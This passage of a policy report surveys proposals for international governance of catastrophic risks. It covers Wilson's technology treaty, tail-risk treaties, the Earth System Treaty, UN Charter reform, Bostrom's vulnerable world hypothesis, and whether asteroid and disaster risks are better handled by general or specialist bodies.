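
Wilson would leave this decision to an expert body of scientists, lawyers, officials and civil society representatives. Its powers would resemble those of the US Environmental Protection Agency. It could ban a technology, require permits, set safety rules and penalise violators even if they had caused no harm. The nuclear and chemical inspectorates, by contrast, can only check compliance with rules that governments have already accepted.

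The experts would apply a strong version of the precautionary principle, the idea that scientific uncertainty should not prevent action against a serious danger. The UN climate convention has a weak version, under which states should not use uncertainty as a reason for delay but are not required to act. Under Wilson's treaty, states would have to act once the evidence gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk was above the acceptable level.

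Wilson's example is a swarm of microscopic robots that search for oil underground. If the experts found reasonable grounds for concern, every member state would have to regulate the robots, or ban them until researchers knew more. The developers could continue only if they rebutted the finding. Member states could overrule the experts by a majority or two-thirds vote.

Developers might find it impossible to prove that an untried machine will never cause a disaster. Wilson also suggests forbidding scientists to synthesise certain deadly viruses until experts have shown that a vaccine works. But researchers may need the virus to develop the vaccine, so the ban could prevent the work needed to lift it. His more cautious rule avoids some of this loss. When nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, states would have to guard against the worst case only if the cost was modest.

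The cautious rule would suit mirror life well. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which they thought could not be made for at least a decade. Banning them now would cost little because no product depends on them, whereas a ban on advanced AI would cost a great deal.

Wilson distrusts scientists who judge the safety of their own work, partly because of a dispute over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Critics feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and judges struggled to assess the claim. *Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson, 2023), a doctoral thesis in law, examines the same dispute. Arvidsson points out that outside reviewers may depend on the specialists they are supposed to check, and would have them ask the narrower question of whether the safety assessment is reliable.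 They would consider how well established the underlying theory is, whether anyone has found errors, and what the assessors stand to gain. If reasonable doubts remained, the project would have to wait.

An accelerator in the United States ran for five years on a flawed safety report. The report relied partly on the fact that similar natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. But the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, no one would be here to observe it. A corrected calculation still gave a very small risk. Arvidsson discusses delays of fifty or a hundred years in such cases. A delay that long is possible for a physics experiment, but governments would be unlikely to accept it for a medicine or for AI with military uses.

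### What laboratories and scientists would have to do

Wilson's proposed treaty would require laboratories above a certain level of danger to register internationally, give notice of certain experiments and open their records to inspectors. Those with the most dangerous engineered pathogens would have to meet biosafety level 4, the strictest standard. Governments would allow only as many such laboratories as they could supervise, and would pay for serious damage if they had failed to regulate them properly.

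The treaty would also cover DNA synthesisers, the machines that assemble genetic material to order. Governments could license them, track them electronically and require software that blocks the production of dangerous sequences. The experts would revise the list of sequences once or twice a year, which partly answers the objection that technical rules soon become outdated. Scientists would need safety training and would have to report colleagues who broke the rules, as American lawyers must.

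These duties would meet the same resistance that ended the talks on biological inspections in 2001. Wilson proposes no special safeguards for trade secrets and no arrangement for military laboratories. Thieves could also use an international register to find the most dangerous pathogens, unless the treaty kept parts of it confidential.

Wilson proposes that experts remove sensitive details from dangerous publications and let scientists publish the rest. The bird flu experiment shows how difficult this is. An American advisory board first recommended withholding the methods, then changed its mind in 2012 after seeing revised papers, which the journals published. The board's second decision may have been right, but the methods could not be made secret again once they were published.

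People who disagreed with the experts could go to a special national "science court" or to a new international court. Before making major decisions that were not urgent, the experts would have to invite and consider public comments. Wilson wants the public to have a say in how much risk is acceptable, which is a question of values that scientists cannot answer for everyone else.

### How governments might adopt the treaty

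*How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies* (Wilson and Baum, 2013) compares the organisations that could start negotiations. The General Assembly is the most common source of global treaties, but only a member state or certain UN bodies can put a treaty on its agenda. The UN Environment Programme has launched several treaties, although AI and engineered viruses seem to be outside its mandate. The WHO had produced only one treaty, on tobacco. UNESCO usually prefers non-binding texts, and the OECD, with 34 members at the time, was too small.

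Wilson and Baum therefore lean towards a new body that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later. Their model is the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a network of governments and campaign groups that drafted the convention on trade in endangered species. They acknowledge that many governments are tired of treaties, and that poorer countries lack the staff to administer more of them. They think only relentless campaigning, an imminent threat or a catastrophe would change this.

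Covid-19 partly tested that prediction. The pandemic led governments to adopt the WHO's second treaty, the pandemic agreement of 2025, but not a treaty on dangerous technologies. UNESCO has acted as Wilson and Baum expected, adopting non-binding recommendations on the ethics of AI in 2021 and of neurotechnology in 2025.

### Duties that begin with a warning

Governments that won't accept burdensome duties now might agree to duties that take effect only if a danger becomes more likely. Rhodes and Kemp call this a "tail risk treaty", after the tail of a probability curve, which represents unlikely but extreme outcomes. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an agreement that activates stronger commitments when early-warning indicators of a possible abrupt change reach a set level. Rhodes and Kemp had mainly environmental dangers in mind. Neither group designed such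 a treaty or explained why states would join.

Members would have to agree in advance on what to measure, what level counts as a warning, who confirms the warning and what everyone must then do. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* argues that early warning is "inert" without planned actions, and notes that nobody has a standing mandate or funding for early action in the Arctic.

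Instruments moored across the Atlantic have measured the strength of its main current system since 2004. In an invented example, members agree that a 25% fall in the ten-year average is the signal. Once a scientific committee confirms the fall, two obligations take effect without another vote by governments. Every member must cut methane emissions by a third within five years, and the richer ones must pay for emergency food stocks.

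Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the current will collapse. The signal would appear in 80% of the cases in which a collapse was coming, and in 10% of those in which it was not. The duties would cost 2% of a year's economic output, and acting on a correct warning would avoid a loss of 20%. Then:

chance that the duties begin = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 13.5%

expected cost = 13.5% × 2% = 0.27% of a year's output

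expected benefit = 0.05 × 0.80 × 20% = 0.8% of a year's output

On these figures, the treaty is worth signing even though its duties will probably never take effect. It works like insurance, and members agree on the terms while they have time to negotiate. But a country that would avoid a loss of only 5% would have an expected benefit of 0.2%, less than its expected cost, so it would want others to pay part of its share.

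Only about 30% of the warnings in this example would be correct. Governments facing the cost could plausibly dispute a warning by attributing it to natural variation, since the measurements cover little more than two decades. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell) cites theory and experiments showing that cooperation is harder when the location of a dangerous threshold is uncertain. An automatic rule would prevent a veto after the warning, but governments could still fight over who sat on the committee.

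A ten-year average is slow to show a sudden change, but a more sensitive measure would cause more false alarms. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025), coral reefs have already passed their tipping point and may functionally collapse within a decade. Some losses are also permanent. Kemp and colleagues cite modelling in which about 2°C of warming starts the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would not regain its present form even if temperatures fell.

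The World Bank's pandemic insurance had this problem. It paid out only when an outbreak met fixed conditions, which for Ebola included at least 20 deaths in a second country. Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, but too few died elsewhere, so the insurance paid nothing. For Covid-19 it paid about $196 million in April 2020, more than two months after the WHO declared an emergency. The conditions were clear enough to prevent most disputes but badly suited to an early response.

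A government could remain a member for years while the expected burden was low, then leave when the warning signal appeared. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement takes one year, and the United States has withdrawn twice. Members could require longer notice and hold any government that left after a warning to the duties the warning had triggered. A government determined to leave might ignore both rules, but doing so would clearly breach its commitments.

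### One treaty or a framework with protocols

Wilson wants a single treaty partly because the technologies overlap. He foresaw that AI might help create dangerous biological or nanotechnological products, and the UN's AI panel has since confirmed the concern about biology. A single treaty could also cover new dangers such as mirror life. It would need to apply everywhere, because research can move to another country. Wilson gives the example of an American physicist who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

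Arvidsson accepts that this breadth makes the treaty flexible, but warns that it may leave less room for rules designed for each technology. A locked laboratory can contain a virus, for example, but does little to contain an AI system that anyone can download. Arvidsson also doubts that the same rules should cover global catastrophic and existential risks, since humanity could recover from the first but not the second. This difference matters less in practice, because a laboratory with an engineered virus needs much the same precautions whether the virus could kill a tenth of humanity or all of it.

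A framework convention would be more flexible. Governments would first agree on general aims, a secretariat and perhaps a shared scientific body, and then negotiate a separate protocol for each technology. A state could join a protocol on DNA synthesis but refuse one on AI. Governments have used this form for the ozone layer, climate change and biodiversity. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons also has separate protocols, including one on blinding lasers.

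The weakness of a framework treaty is that its protocols may come late or never. The first ozone protocol came two years after its framework treaty, but the first climate protocol took five years, and the United States never ratified it. Rhodes and Kemp found in 2019 that talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had achieved nothing because the great powers were not interested.

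Wilson's treaty would avoid such delays by letting a simple or two-thirds majority of members make changes that bind all of them, including adding a technology. He cites the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule as a model, but adding a chemical to that protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Governments with large AI or biotechnology industries would probably refuse to join a treaty that gave other countries so much power over them.

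A framework with protocols therefore seems more achievable. Members could still use majority votes for the limited purpose of updating technical lists, such as the DNA sequences that machines must not make. These rules go out of date fastest, and a state would still know which technology it had agreed to regulate.

Governments have so far dealt with each technology separately. Arvidsson cites the international lawyer Silja Voeneky, who found that no treaty covers existential risk from scientific research. The Council of Europe opened a framework convention on AI for signature in 2024, but the convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national security and most research on systems not yet in use, where some of the most serious dangers might first appear.

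*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) combines Wilson's regulators with duties that depend on a signal, though only for AI. It recommends a treaty under which strict oversight would begin once a developer used more than a set amount of computing power. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the developer's models, information security and management. The institutes could also pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the post that announced the proposal.

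Computing power is easier to measure than danger, and a threshold based on it would give a signal before a system was finished. But a developer can hide a training run more easily than a country can hide a change in an ocean current, so the institutes would need independent information about who owns the chips and how they use them. Engineers also keep finding ways to build equally capable systems with less computing power, so a growing number of dangerous systems would fall below the threshold unless members regularly lowered it.

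## Proposals for binding authority over every global threat

Grant Wilson's treaty would regulate a few technologies, but other proposals would put most global dangers under binding rules. An Australian group wants a single treaty on ten threats. Three specialists in international institutions would rewrite the UN Charter to give the UN a legislature, compulsory courts and an army. Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that civilisation may need much stronger global governance to survive the technologies it invents, though he has not designed an institution to provide it.

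### The Earth System Treaty

The Council for the Human Future, a Canberra group, wants governments to negotiate the treaty under the UN. Julian Cribb, a science writer who speaks for the group, outlined it in July 2023 in *We need an Earth System Treaty to save civilisation*, which the website Pearls and Irritations also published. The table's last column shows whether each threat has a matching "planetary boundary", one of nine environmental limits that scientists have proposed and Cribb wants the treaty to adopt.

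| Threat | What the treaty would include | Planetary boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction of species | A plan to restore forests, oceans and wildlife | Yes |
| Resource depletion | An agreement to reuse materials and end waste | Partly, for water and land |
| Chemical pollution | A plan to end it | Yes |
| Climate change | An international plan | Yes |
| Nuclear and other new weapons | A ban on nuclear weapons | No |
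| Food shortages | A plan for a renewable food supply | Partly, for fertiliser |
| Overpopulation | A plan for voluntary reduction | No |
| Pandemics | A plan to foresee and prevent them | No |
| Uncontrolled technologies | A Global Technology Convention | No |
| Misinformation | A World Truth Commission | No |

Cribb values the boundaries because they rest on measurement instead of lobbying or opinion. But half of the threats fall outside them. Even for the climate, where scientists can measure the carbon dioxide in the air, the choice of limit depends partly on how much risk people will accept. The proposed boundary is 350 parts per million, and the air already contains more than 420. A global limit also doesn't determine how much India or the United States may each emit, which governments have argued about for thirty years.

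Most of the duties are promises to make a plan. The nuclear ban is more definite, but a treaty containing that ban has been in force since 2021 and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Cribb's outline also includes a world currency and all 17 of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It leaves out asteroids and super-volcanoes because Cribb counts only threats that people cause.

In a later article, *Ten threats, one emergency*, Cribb calls the treaty a "single, binding, legal agreement", but he mentions no inspectors, court or penalties in either piece. Bob Douglas, a retired public health academic on the Council's board, told the journalist Geoff Holland that member states would bind themselves to accept and promote the treaty's standards. Each state would apparently have to enforce the standards on itself.

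Individuals, companies and campaign groups could sign too, which Cribb considers the treaty's most radical feature. Their signatures would be pledges without legal force. Cribb hopes mass support would push governments to act, but a petition for the treaty, *Save a Habitable Earth for our Children*, had only 5,075 supporters by 2026, almost three years after it began.

The best-known organisation to show interest is the Club of Rome, a network of scientists, economists and former officials. Participants in an online meeting it held in July 2024 supported the idea of the treaty as a first step, according to the Club of Rome's *Roundtable on the Human Future* (2024). The Council for the Human Future co-hosted the meeting and Cribb coordinated it, so the endorsement was hardly independent. The participants did not try to agree on specific policies.

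Any UN member could propose the treaty, but none appears to have done so. Douglas hoped to start in the Australian Capital Territory by getting voters to discuss the treaty before the October 2024 local election, but was unsure whether a worldwide movement would follow. Cribb weakens the case for the treaty by exaggerating. For example, he writes that warming now feeds itself and that people are powerless to halt it, but if that were true, a climate treaty could achieve very little.

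### A new constitution for the UN

In 2017 the Global Challenges Foundation ran a competition for better ways to govern global catastrophic risks. The economist Augusto Lopez-Claros, the lawyer Maja Groff and the former UN environment official Arthur Dahl were among the winners in May 2018, according to the International Environment Forum, which Dahl heads. They expanded their entry, *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, into a book of the same name in 2020. They want the UN to have what a well-run country has, including laws, courts and a means of enforcement. The table gives the design in their prize entry.

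| Body | Members | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | 758 representatives, from 1 to 40 per state | Binding laws on peace, security and the global environment |
| Second chamber | Advocates from civil society | Advice at first, later a share in lawmaking |
| Executive Council, replacing the Security Council | 24 states | Carries out the Assembly's decisions and oversees the UN |
| International Court of Justice | 15 judges with single nine-year terms | Rules on legal disputes without needing the states' consent |
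| Human Rights Tribunal | Not specified | Binding rulings on complaints by individuals |
| International Security Force | 500,000 to 1 million full-time volunteers, plus reserves | Keeps the peace and, as a last resort, enforces court rulings |

Every state would also have to accept the International Criminal Court. A bill of rights would limit what the UN itself could do, and a special chamber of the International Court of Justice would interpret it.

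Each state currently has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the plan, China, India and the United States would have 40 representatives each, the next five most populous countries would have 20 each, and the 40 smallest countries would have one each. Each representative from India would serve about 36 million people, and each from the United States fewer than 9 million. National parliaments would choose the representatives for the first eight years. Voters would elect half of them for the next eight years and all of them after that.

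Sensitive decisions could require the support of two-thirds of the representatives from the 19 most populous countries. Those countries would have 330 seats, so 111 votes could block a decision. China, India and the United States would have 120 seats between them, so they could block one together.

The three most populous countries would have permanent seats on the Executive Council. Eight of the next 16 would serve at a time, in four-year rotations, and the Assembly would choose the other 13 members. Important decisions would need 16 of the 24 votes, including at least five from the eight most populous members and nine from the other 16. No state would have a veto, but any four of the eight most populous members could block a decision.

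The Assembly could not make laws on every kind of catastrophe. It could regulate emissions and probably, as a security matter, engineered pathogens, but its initial powers might not cover a natural pandemic or an AI accident. Lopez-Claros and colleagues would expand those powers in stages, with a review every five years. An Office of Technology Assessment would report on technologies that might need global laws.

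A full-time force of 800,000 would cost an estimated $70 billion a year, roughly twenty times the UN's regular budget for 2026. States would pay the UN a fixed share of their sales taxes or other indirect taxes, so that a government could not withhold money during a dispute. A contribution of 0.1% of world output would have raised $75.5 billion in 2016.

All states would meanwhile disarm together over about ten years, keeping only what they needed for a narrow form of self-defence. Disarming simultaneously and in proportion would avoid the dispute over who goes first that helped defeat the Baruch Plan. But even a million soldiers could not safely force a nuclear-armed state to obey. The force would be effective against great powers only after they had disarmed, and they would be unlikely to disarm until they trusted it to protect them.

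### What it takes to amend the Charter

Under Article 108 of the UN Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, now 129 of 193. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional procedures. Once ratified, the amendment binds every member, even those that voted against it.

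The permanent members can veto a Charter amendment at ratification, but not in the General Assembly's vote. In 1963 only one of the five voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 to 15 seats. All five had ratified the change by 1965, so great powers sometimes accept an amendment they first opposed. But that amendment did not affect their vetoes or permanent seats. States have amended the Charter only twice since, most recently in 1973, when they enlarged the UN's Economic and Social Council.

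The new Executive Council would require far more of the Security Council's five permanent members, because each would have to ratify its own loss of power. Britain and France are not among the 19 most populous countries, so they would have to win election like most other states. Russia would rotate on and off the Executive Council, serving about half the time. China and the United States would keep permanent seats but lose their vetoes.

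Lopez-Claros and colleagues suggest starting with a general conference to review the Charter. Two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, and no permanent member can veto the call. But all five permanent members must ratify any amendment the conference adopts. If they refuse, the next step would be to remove the rule that requires their agreement, but that would also take an amendment ratified by all five.

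Another option is to change the rule through practice. This has happened before. The Charter appears to require every permanent member to vote for a Security Council resolution, but the Council has long adopted resolutions even when a permanent member abstains. However, the permanent members accepted that change and lost nothing by it.

As a last resort, willing states could set up an organisation under a new charter, as they did with the International Criminal Court. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the court and would probably not join this organisation either. It would then have no authority over the three largest nuclear arsenals or the companies that build the most capable AI.

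A second chamber could start sooner, without a Charter amendment, as an advisory body to the General Assembly. In *Reform of the UN*, the Global Governance Forum, which grew out of the prize-winning group, describes a similar World Parliamentary Assembly as a transitional step and calls Charter amendment "a big obstacle for now".

The Global Governance Forum nevertheless published a complete draft of a second Charter in 2024. Its main addition is an Earth System Council that could pass binding environmental laws. The Forum calls the response to this idea "overwhelmingly positive", but it is judging its own proposal, and the draft needs ratifications to take effect. In *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024), Lopez-Claros wonders whether reform will come through diplomacy or only "after unimagined horrors of global magnitude". The founding of the UN in 1945, after the Second World War, gives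 some support to the second possibility.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have known in advance that bombs would need rare materials that only a large industry can produce.

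His argument has three premises:

1. Continued invention may produce a technology with which a few people or states could devastate civilisation.
2. Present institutions could not reliably stop them.
3. Only prevention that works almost perfectly, everywhere in the world, would be enough.

If all three are true, there is a reason to build much stronger policing within countries and much stronger governance between them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

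The second premise rests on what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition", which has three features. States cannot watch their people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, and no world body can make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Some arithmetic shows why prevention would have to be so reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose 8,000 people each try to destroy a city and the police stop 99% of them. The other 80 succeed. If the weapon were instead a virus that could kill billions after a single release, the police would have to stop each attempt with a probability of 99.991% to have about an even chance of stopping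 them all:

0.99991^8,000 ≈ 0.49

A country with 1% of the world's people would have about 80 of the attackers. If it did nothing to stop them, perfect policing everywhere else would not save anyone. Bostrom therefore thinks other states would have grounds to act against a country that refused to monitor its citizens, even out of respect for their privacy.

Policing individuals does not help when governments are the danger. For example, new technology might let whichever side attacked first in a nuclear war escape retaliation. Each government would then have a reason to strike first, and Bostrom thinks only an authority above both could reliably remove that reason. The same would apply if climate change were far worse than it is and some states refused to cut emissions. Stronger governance would help less with an invention whose danger nobody suspects, because even governments that cooperated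 perfectly would go ahead with it.

The conclusion depends mainly on the third premise. Many people accept the first two for engineered pathogens, but they can still reject world governance if they think vaccines, air filters and control over DNA synthesis would be enough, because a technology with an adequate defence is not a black ball. Bostrom shows that narrower measures would fail against some imaginable inventions, such as the bomb made of glass and metal, but not that any such invention is possible. He says it is an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

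The economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection in "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a post on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. He has seen no data showing that individuals or small groups can do more harm over time, and he warns against basing general policy on very unlikely extreme cases. The lack of a trend is only somewhat reassuring, because a black ball could appear without one. But Hanson is right that a hypothetical weapon is a weak justification for policing everyone on Earth.

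Nathan and Hyams read Bostrom as giving a strong reason for world government and unprecedented surveillance, but he says the strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He does not judge whether the reason outweighs the drawbacks, including the danger of despotism. To illustrate what full protection might involve, he describes a world in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. He does not recommend building this system, which would cost more than a trillion dollars a year at his figure of $140 per person.

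Bostrom does recommend more modest steps, such as background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of biological equipment, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. He also recommends that governments slow the most dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. These measures resemble parts of Wilson's treaty. Bostrom warns that they would cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a time.

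Waiting for a clear warning might not work either, because a dangerous method could spread online within hours, while a surveillance system would take years to build and a treaty could take decades. Bostrom therefore considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. He accepts that this would make oppression easier. Governments would also have to pay for the most intrusive policing in history before anyone could show that it was needed.

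### From the present to binding authority

The proposals differ most in who could enforce the rules and whose consent they would need.

| | Earth System Treaty | Charter reform | Bostrom's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states would have to do | Ban nuclear weapons and make plans for the other threats | Obey the Assembly's laws and the courts, disarm, and pay a share of taxes | Prevent mass destruction at home and accept limits on their own most dangerous actions |
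| Who would enforce it | Nobody named | Courts, sanctions and a UN force | Any authority strong enough |
| States it would bind | Those that join | All UN members | All, including those that object |
| Consent needed | One state to propose it, then each state that joins | Two-thirds of members and all five permanent members | Not specified |

The Earth System Treaty is the easiest to start and would change the least, since any state that disliked a duty could stay out. Charter reform would bind everyone, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States could each block it. Bostrom notes that, for his hypothesis, a dominant superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would do as well as a reformed UN, so his argument does not require states to agree. Lopez-Claros and colleagues want elected representatives and a bill of rights, so they could accept his premises and still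 reject the superpower option.

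## One body for all hazards or one for each

Most of these proposals would put many dangers under one institution, whereas governments have usually created a separate body for each. An all-hazards body has a mandate that covers extreme risk from any source, while a hazard-specific body deals with one danger or family of dangers. Some evidence about the two approaches comes from a pair of small groups that deal with asteroids and from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which has a broad mandate.

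### What a general body could do

Some hazards have no international body responsible for them. Rhodes and Kemp found that UNESCO's geohazards programme mentioned super-volcanic eruptions as a threat to humankind but apparently did no work on them. Governments could create a volcano agency, but they would first have to notice the gap and care about it, and they would have to do the same for every other neglected hazard. A general body would be responsible for all such hazards from the start.

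This argument is strongest for unknown hazards, because nobody can set up an agency for a danger nobody has identified. Rhodes and Kemp point out that people still know what they want to protect, such as human health and food crops. Doctors might notice a strange illness, for example, before anyone knew its cause. Rhodes and Kemp also suspect that unknown risks are more likely to arise where different technologies meet, so the search for them needs people from many fields. But Rhodes and Kemp give higher priority to general preparedness than to this search, and preparedness would help with known dangers too.

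Action against one hazard can also make another worse. Space agencies are studying whether a nuclear explosive could push an asteroid off course, which might be the only option for a large one discovered late. A programme to do this would give nuclear-armed states another reason to keep their weapons, and treaties ban nuclear explosions in space. Asteroid specialists may not be the best people to weigh these dangers against each other. Rhodes and Kemp suggest a coordinating body for the whole UN system could help in such cases.

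A general body could make specialists use the same definitions, so that governments could compare their estimates. Sundaram and Mani cite Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from volcanoes this century, and a 2022 article, co-written by Mani, that gives a 1 in 6 chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more. They suggest that Ord's figure may be a severe underestimate that could lead to volcano research losing its funding. But the higher figure includes eruptions like that of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815, which caused famines but did not come close to ending civilisation.

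The last argument is that different hazards can have the same consequences. Sundaram and Mani describe a scheme that classifies catastrophes by the vital system they would damage, how the damage would spread, and why prevention would fail. An asteroid could cause a global catastrophe if nobody could deflect it, dust from the impact spread around the world, and harvests failed. Only the deflection requires asteroid specialists.

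### What specialists do better

The asteroid groups show the advantages of a narrow mandate. Both began with recommendations from a UN committee on outer space in 2013. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links the observatories and institutes that find and track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) consists of 20 space agencies and similar bodies that could help deflect an asteroid.

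The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) have unusually clear duties. If an asteroid wider than 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, IAWN tells the UN's space office, which informs every member state. If the asteroid is wider than 50 metres and could hit within 50 years, SMPAG also starts to assess possible missions.

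The groups first had to use these rules in 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered an asteroid called 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and three centres calculated its orbit independently. By 29 January they put the chance of an impact in 2032 at 1.3%, and the UN notified all its members. The estimate rose to 3.1%, then fell to 0.004% by 24 February as astronomers collected more data. They later measured the asteroid at about 60 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. SMPAG met but decided it was too early to plan a mission. Romana Kofler, who works with both groups at the UN's space office, gives this account in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* (2025).

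In *Conclusion*, from the same foundation's annual report, Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape contrast this response with the lack of any comparable mechanism for a collapse of the Atlantic current system, which they consider far more likely. They use the contrast to criticise fragmented governance, but it supports having separate specialist bodies at least as well, because specialists created the asteroid rules and another specialist group could do the same for the Atlantic. That group's job would be harder, since nobody can forecast an ocean current as precisely as an asteroid's path.

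A narrow technical purpose also makes it easier for rivals to cooperate. SMPAG's members include the space agencies of the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine, although neither the Russian nor the Ukrainian agency attended its October 2025 meeting. The groups had little reason to compete with other UN bodies, because none was doing their work. A general body would overlap with the World Health Organization on pandemics and the International Atomic Energy Agency on nuclear material, and both have their own budgets and governing boards.

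The remaining argument for separate bodies is that one failure would not affect every hazard. Suppose five bodies cover one hazard each, and each has a 10% chance of being unable to work in a given year, perhaps because of a budget dispute. If the failures are independent:

chance that all five fail = 0.1^5 = 0.001%

chance that at least one fails = 1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

If five hazards each had their own body, and each body had an independent 10% chance of failing, half a hazard would be uncovered on average. The average would be the same if a single body with a 10% chance of failure covered all five. However, the single body would leave every hazard uncovered whenever it failed, while five separate bodies would be very unlikely to fail all at once.

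International bodies may not fail independently, because many rely on the same donors. The United States, for example, has cut its support for several of them at once. A specialist group can also depend heavily on one member. NASA pays for much of the world's asteroid search, and one of its officials coordinates IAWN. Rhodes and Kemp warned in 2019 that the arrangement needed a way to continue if a major partner left. NASA took part in SMPAG's October 2025 meeting only through recordings, probably because of the partial US government shutdown.

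### Good detection, weak preparation

The asteroid groups are much less ready for an impact that nobody can prevent. *When It Strikes, Are We Ready?* (Ravan, De Groeve and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at a 2021 planetary defence conference, where astronomers announced an imaginary asteroid that might hit the Earth in about six months. Deflection usually takes years of preparation, so the exercise soon turned to evacuation. Ten disaster specialists joined the panels. The predicted impact area narrowed to the borders of Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic.

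Uncertainty about where the asteroid would hit made planning very difficult. In an example from Ravan and colleagues, the danger zone measures 100 by 1,000 kilometres, but the damage will cover only 10 by 10 kilometres. Governments would have to evacuate a thousand times as much land as necessary, or wait for a better forecast and have less time to move people. Ravan and colleagues thought Europe could probably cope, with help from abroad, but were more worried about other regions.

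The groups have been slow to fill this gap. SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) lists eleven work plan items, nearly all about space missions and none specifically about evacuation, food or recovery. IAWN's *Summary* (2026) records that its leaders want emergency services to take a fuller part in the next exercise, in Montreal in 2027. Someone suggested a scenario with an impact probability above 10%, to give those services a reason to get involved. UN staff who work with disaster agencies also said astronomers and emergency planners needed to use the same language.

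Specialisation is not the only cause of this gap, since the general disaster agencies that would handle the aftermath of an impact have not prepared for it either. The gap matters less for the largest asteroids, those wider than one kilometre, which could cool the whole planet but are unlikely to arrive unexpectedly. Astronomers have found 878 of them near Earth and believe this is more than 96% of the total, so fewer than 40 should remain undiscovered.

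### A general mandate that left out the worst cases

UNDRR helps governments carry out the Sendai Framework, a non-binding agreement that runs from 2015 to 2030. Ravan and colleagues say that the framework does not mention high-impact, low-probability events. It does not use that phrase, but it applies to both frequent and infrequent disasters, whether natural or man-made, so it covers a super-volcanic eruption. The framework does not cover nuclear war, because the definitions that governments adopted in 2017 exclude armed conflict.

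The framework's targets help to explain why officials concentrate on ordinary disasters. Governments promised, for example, to reduce the average death rate from disasters in 2020–2030 compared with 2005–2015. A country can show progress on this target within a few years if it builds flood defences, but it will probably show none if it stores food for an eruption expected once in several centuries, however sensible that is. A general mandate allows an office to work on extreme risks but gives its staff no reason to put them ahead of floods and earthquakes.

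The office has at least studied the subject. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, set out to identify which of 302 known hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. UNDRR had compiled the list with the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations. The researchers reviewed the literature, held two consultations with experts and used 254 responses to a survey of specialists linked to the office. They then chose the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most:

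- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, and radiation
- infrastructure disruption and failures of internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes

Respondents also named climate change and AI, neither of which was on the original list.

The method measures how widely respondents agreed that a hazard could escalate, not how dangerous it is. All 26 people who assessed international armed conflict thought it could escalate, so it scored 100%. Flash floods scored 49%, with 38 people answering yes and 39 no. A hazard needed only five responses to qualify, so a handful of specialists could put their own subject near the top. This may be why the final ten include algal blooms but not asteroids, although the authors use an asteroid impact as an example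 of an event that could cause extinction. The list is useful as a set of suggestions, but governments should not use it to set priorities.

More importantly, the study argues that these hazards all spread quickly, cross borders, damage several vital systems and overwhelm emergency services. Stauffer and colleagues conclude that a measure designed for one hazard may work for others, which favours some general planning. But they write that no single institution has the legitimacy to act alone on a global scale. They think central government departments will probably have to handle such risks, because disaster agencies are already busy.

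Sundaram and Mani reviewed the literature to inform this study, although their review appeared two years later. They found that governments are even less systematic about managing the weaknesses that turn a disaster into a catastrophe, such as fragile food supplies, than about managing the hazards themselves. This finding supports a body that looks beyond single hazards, but they did not test whether such a body would do better.

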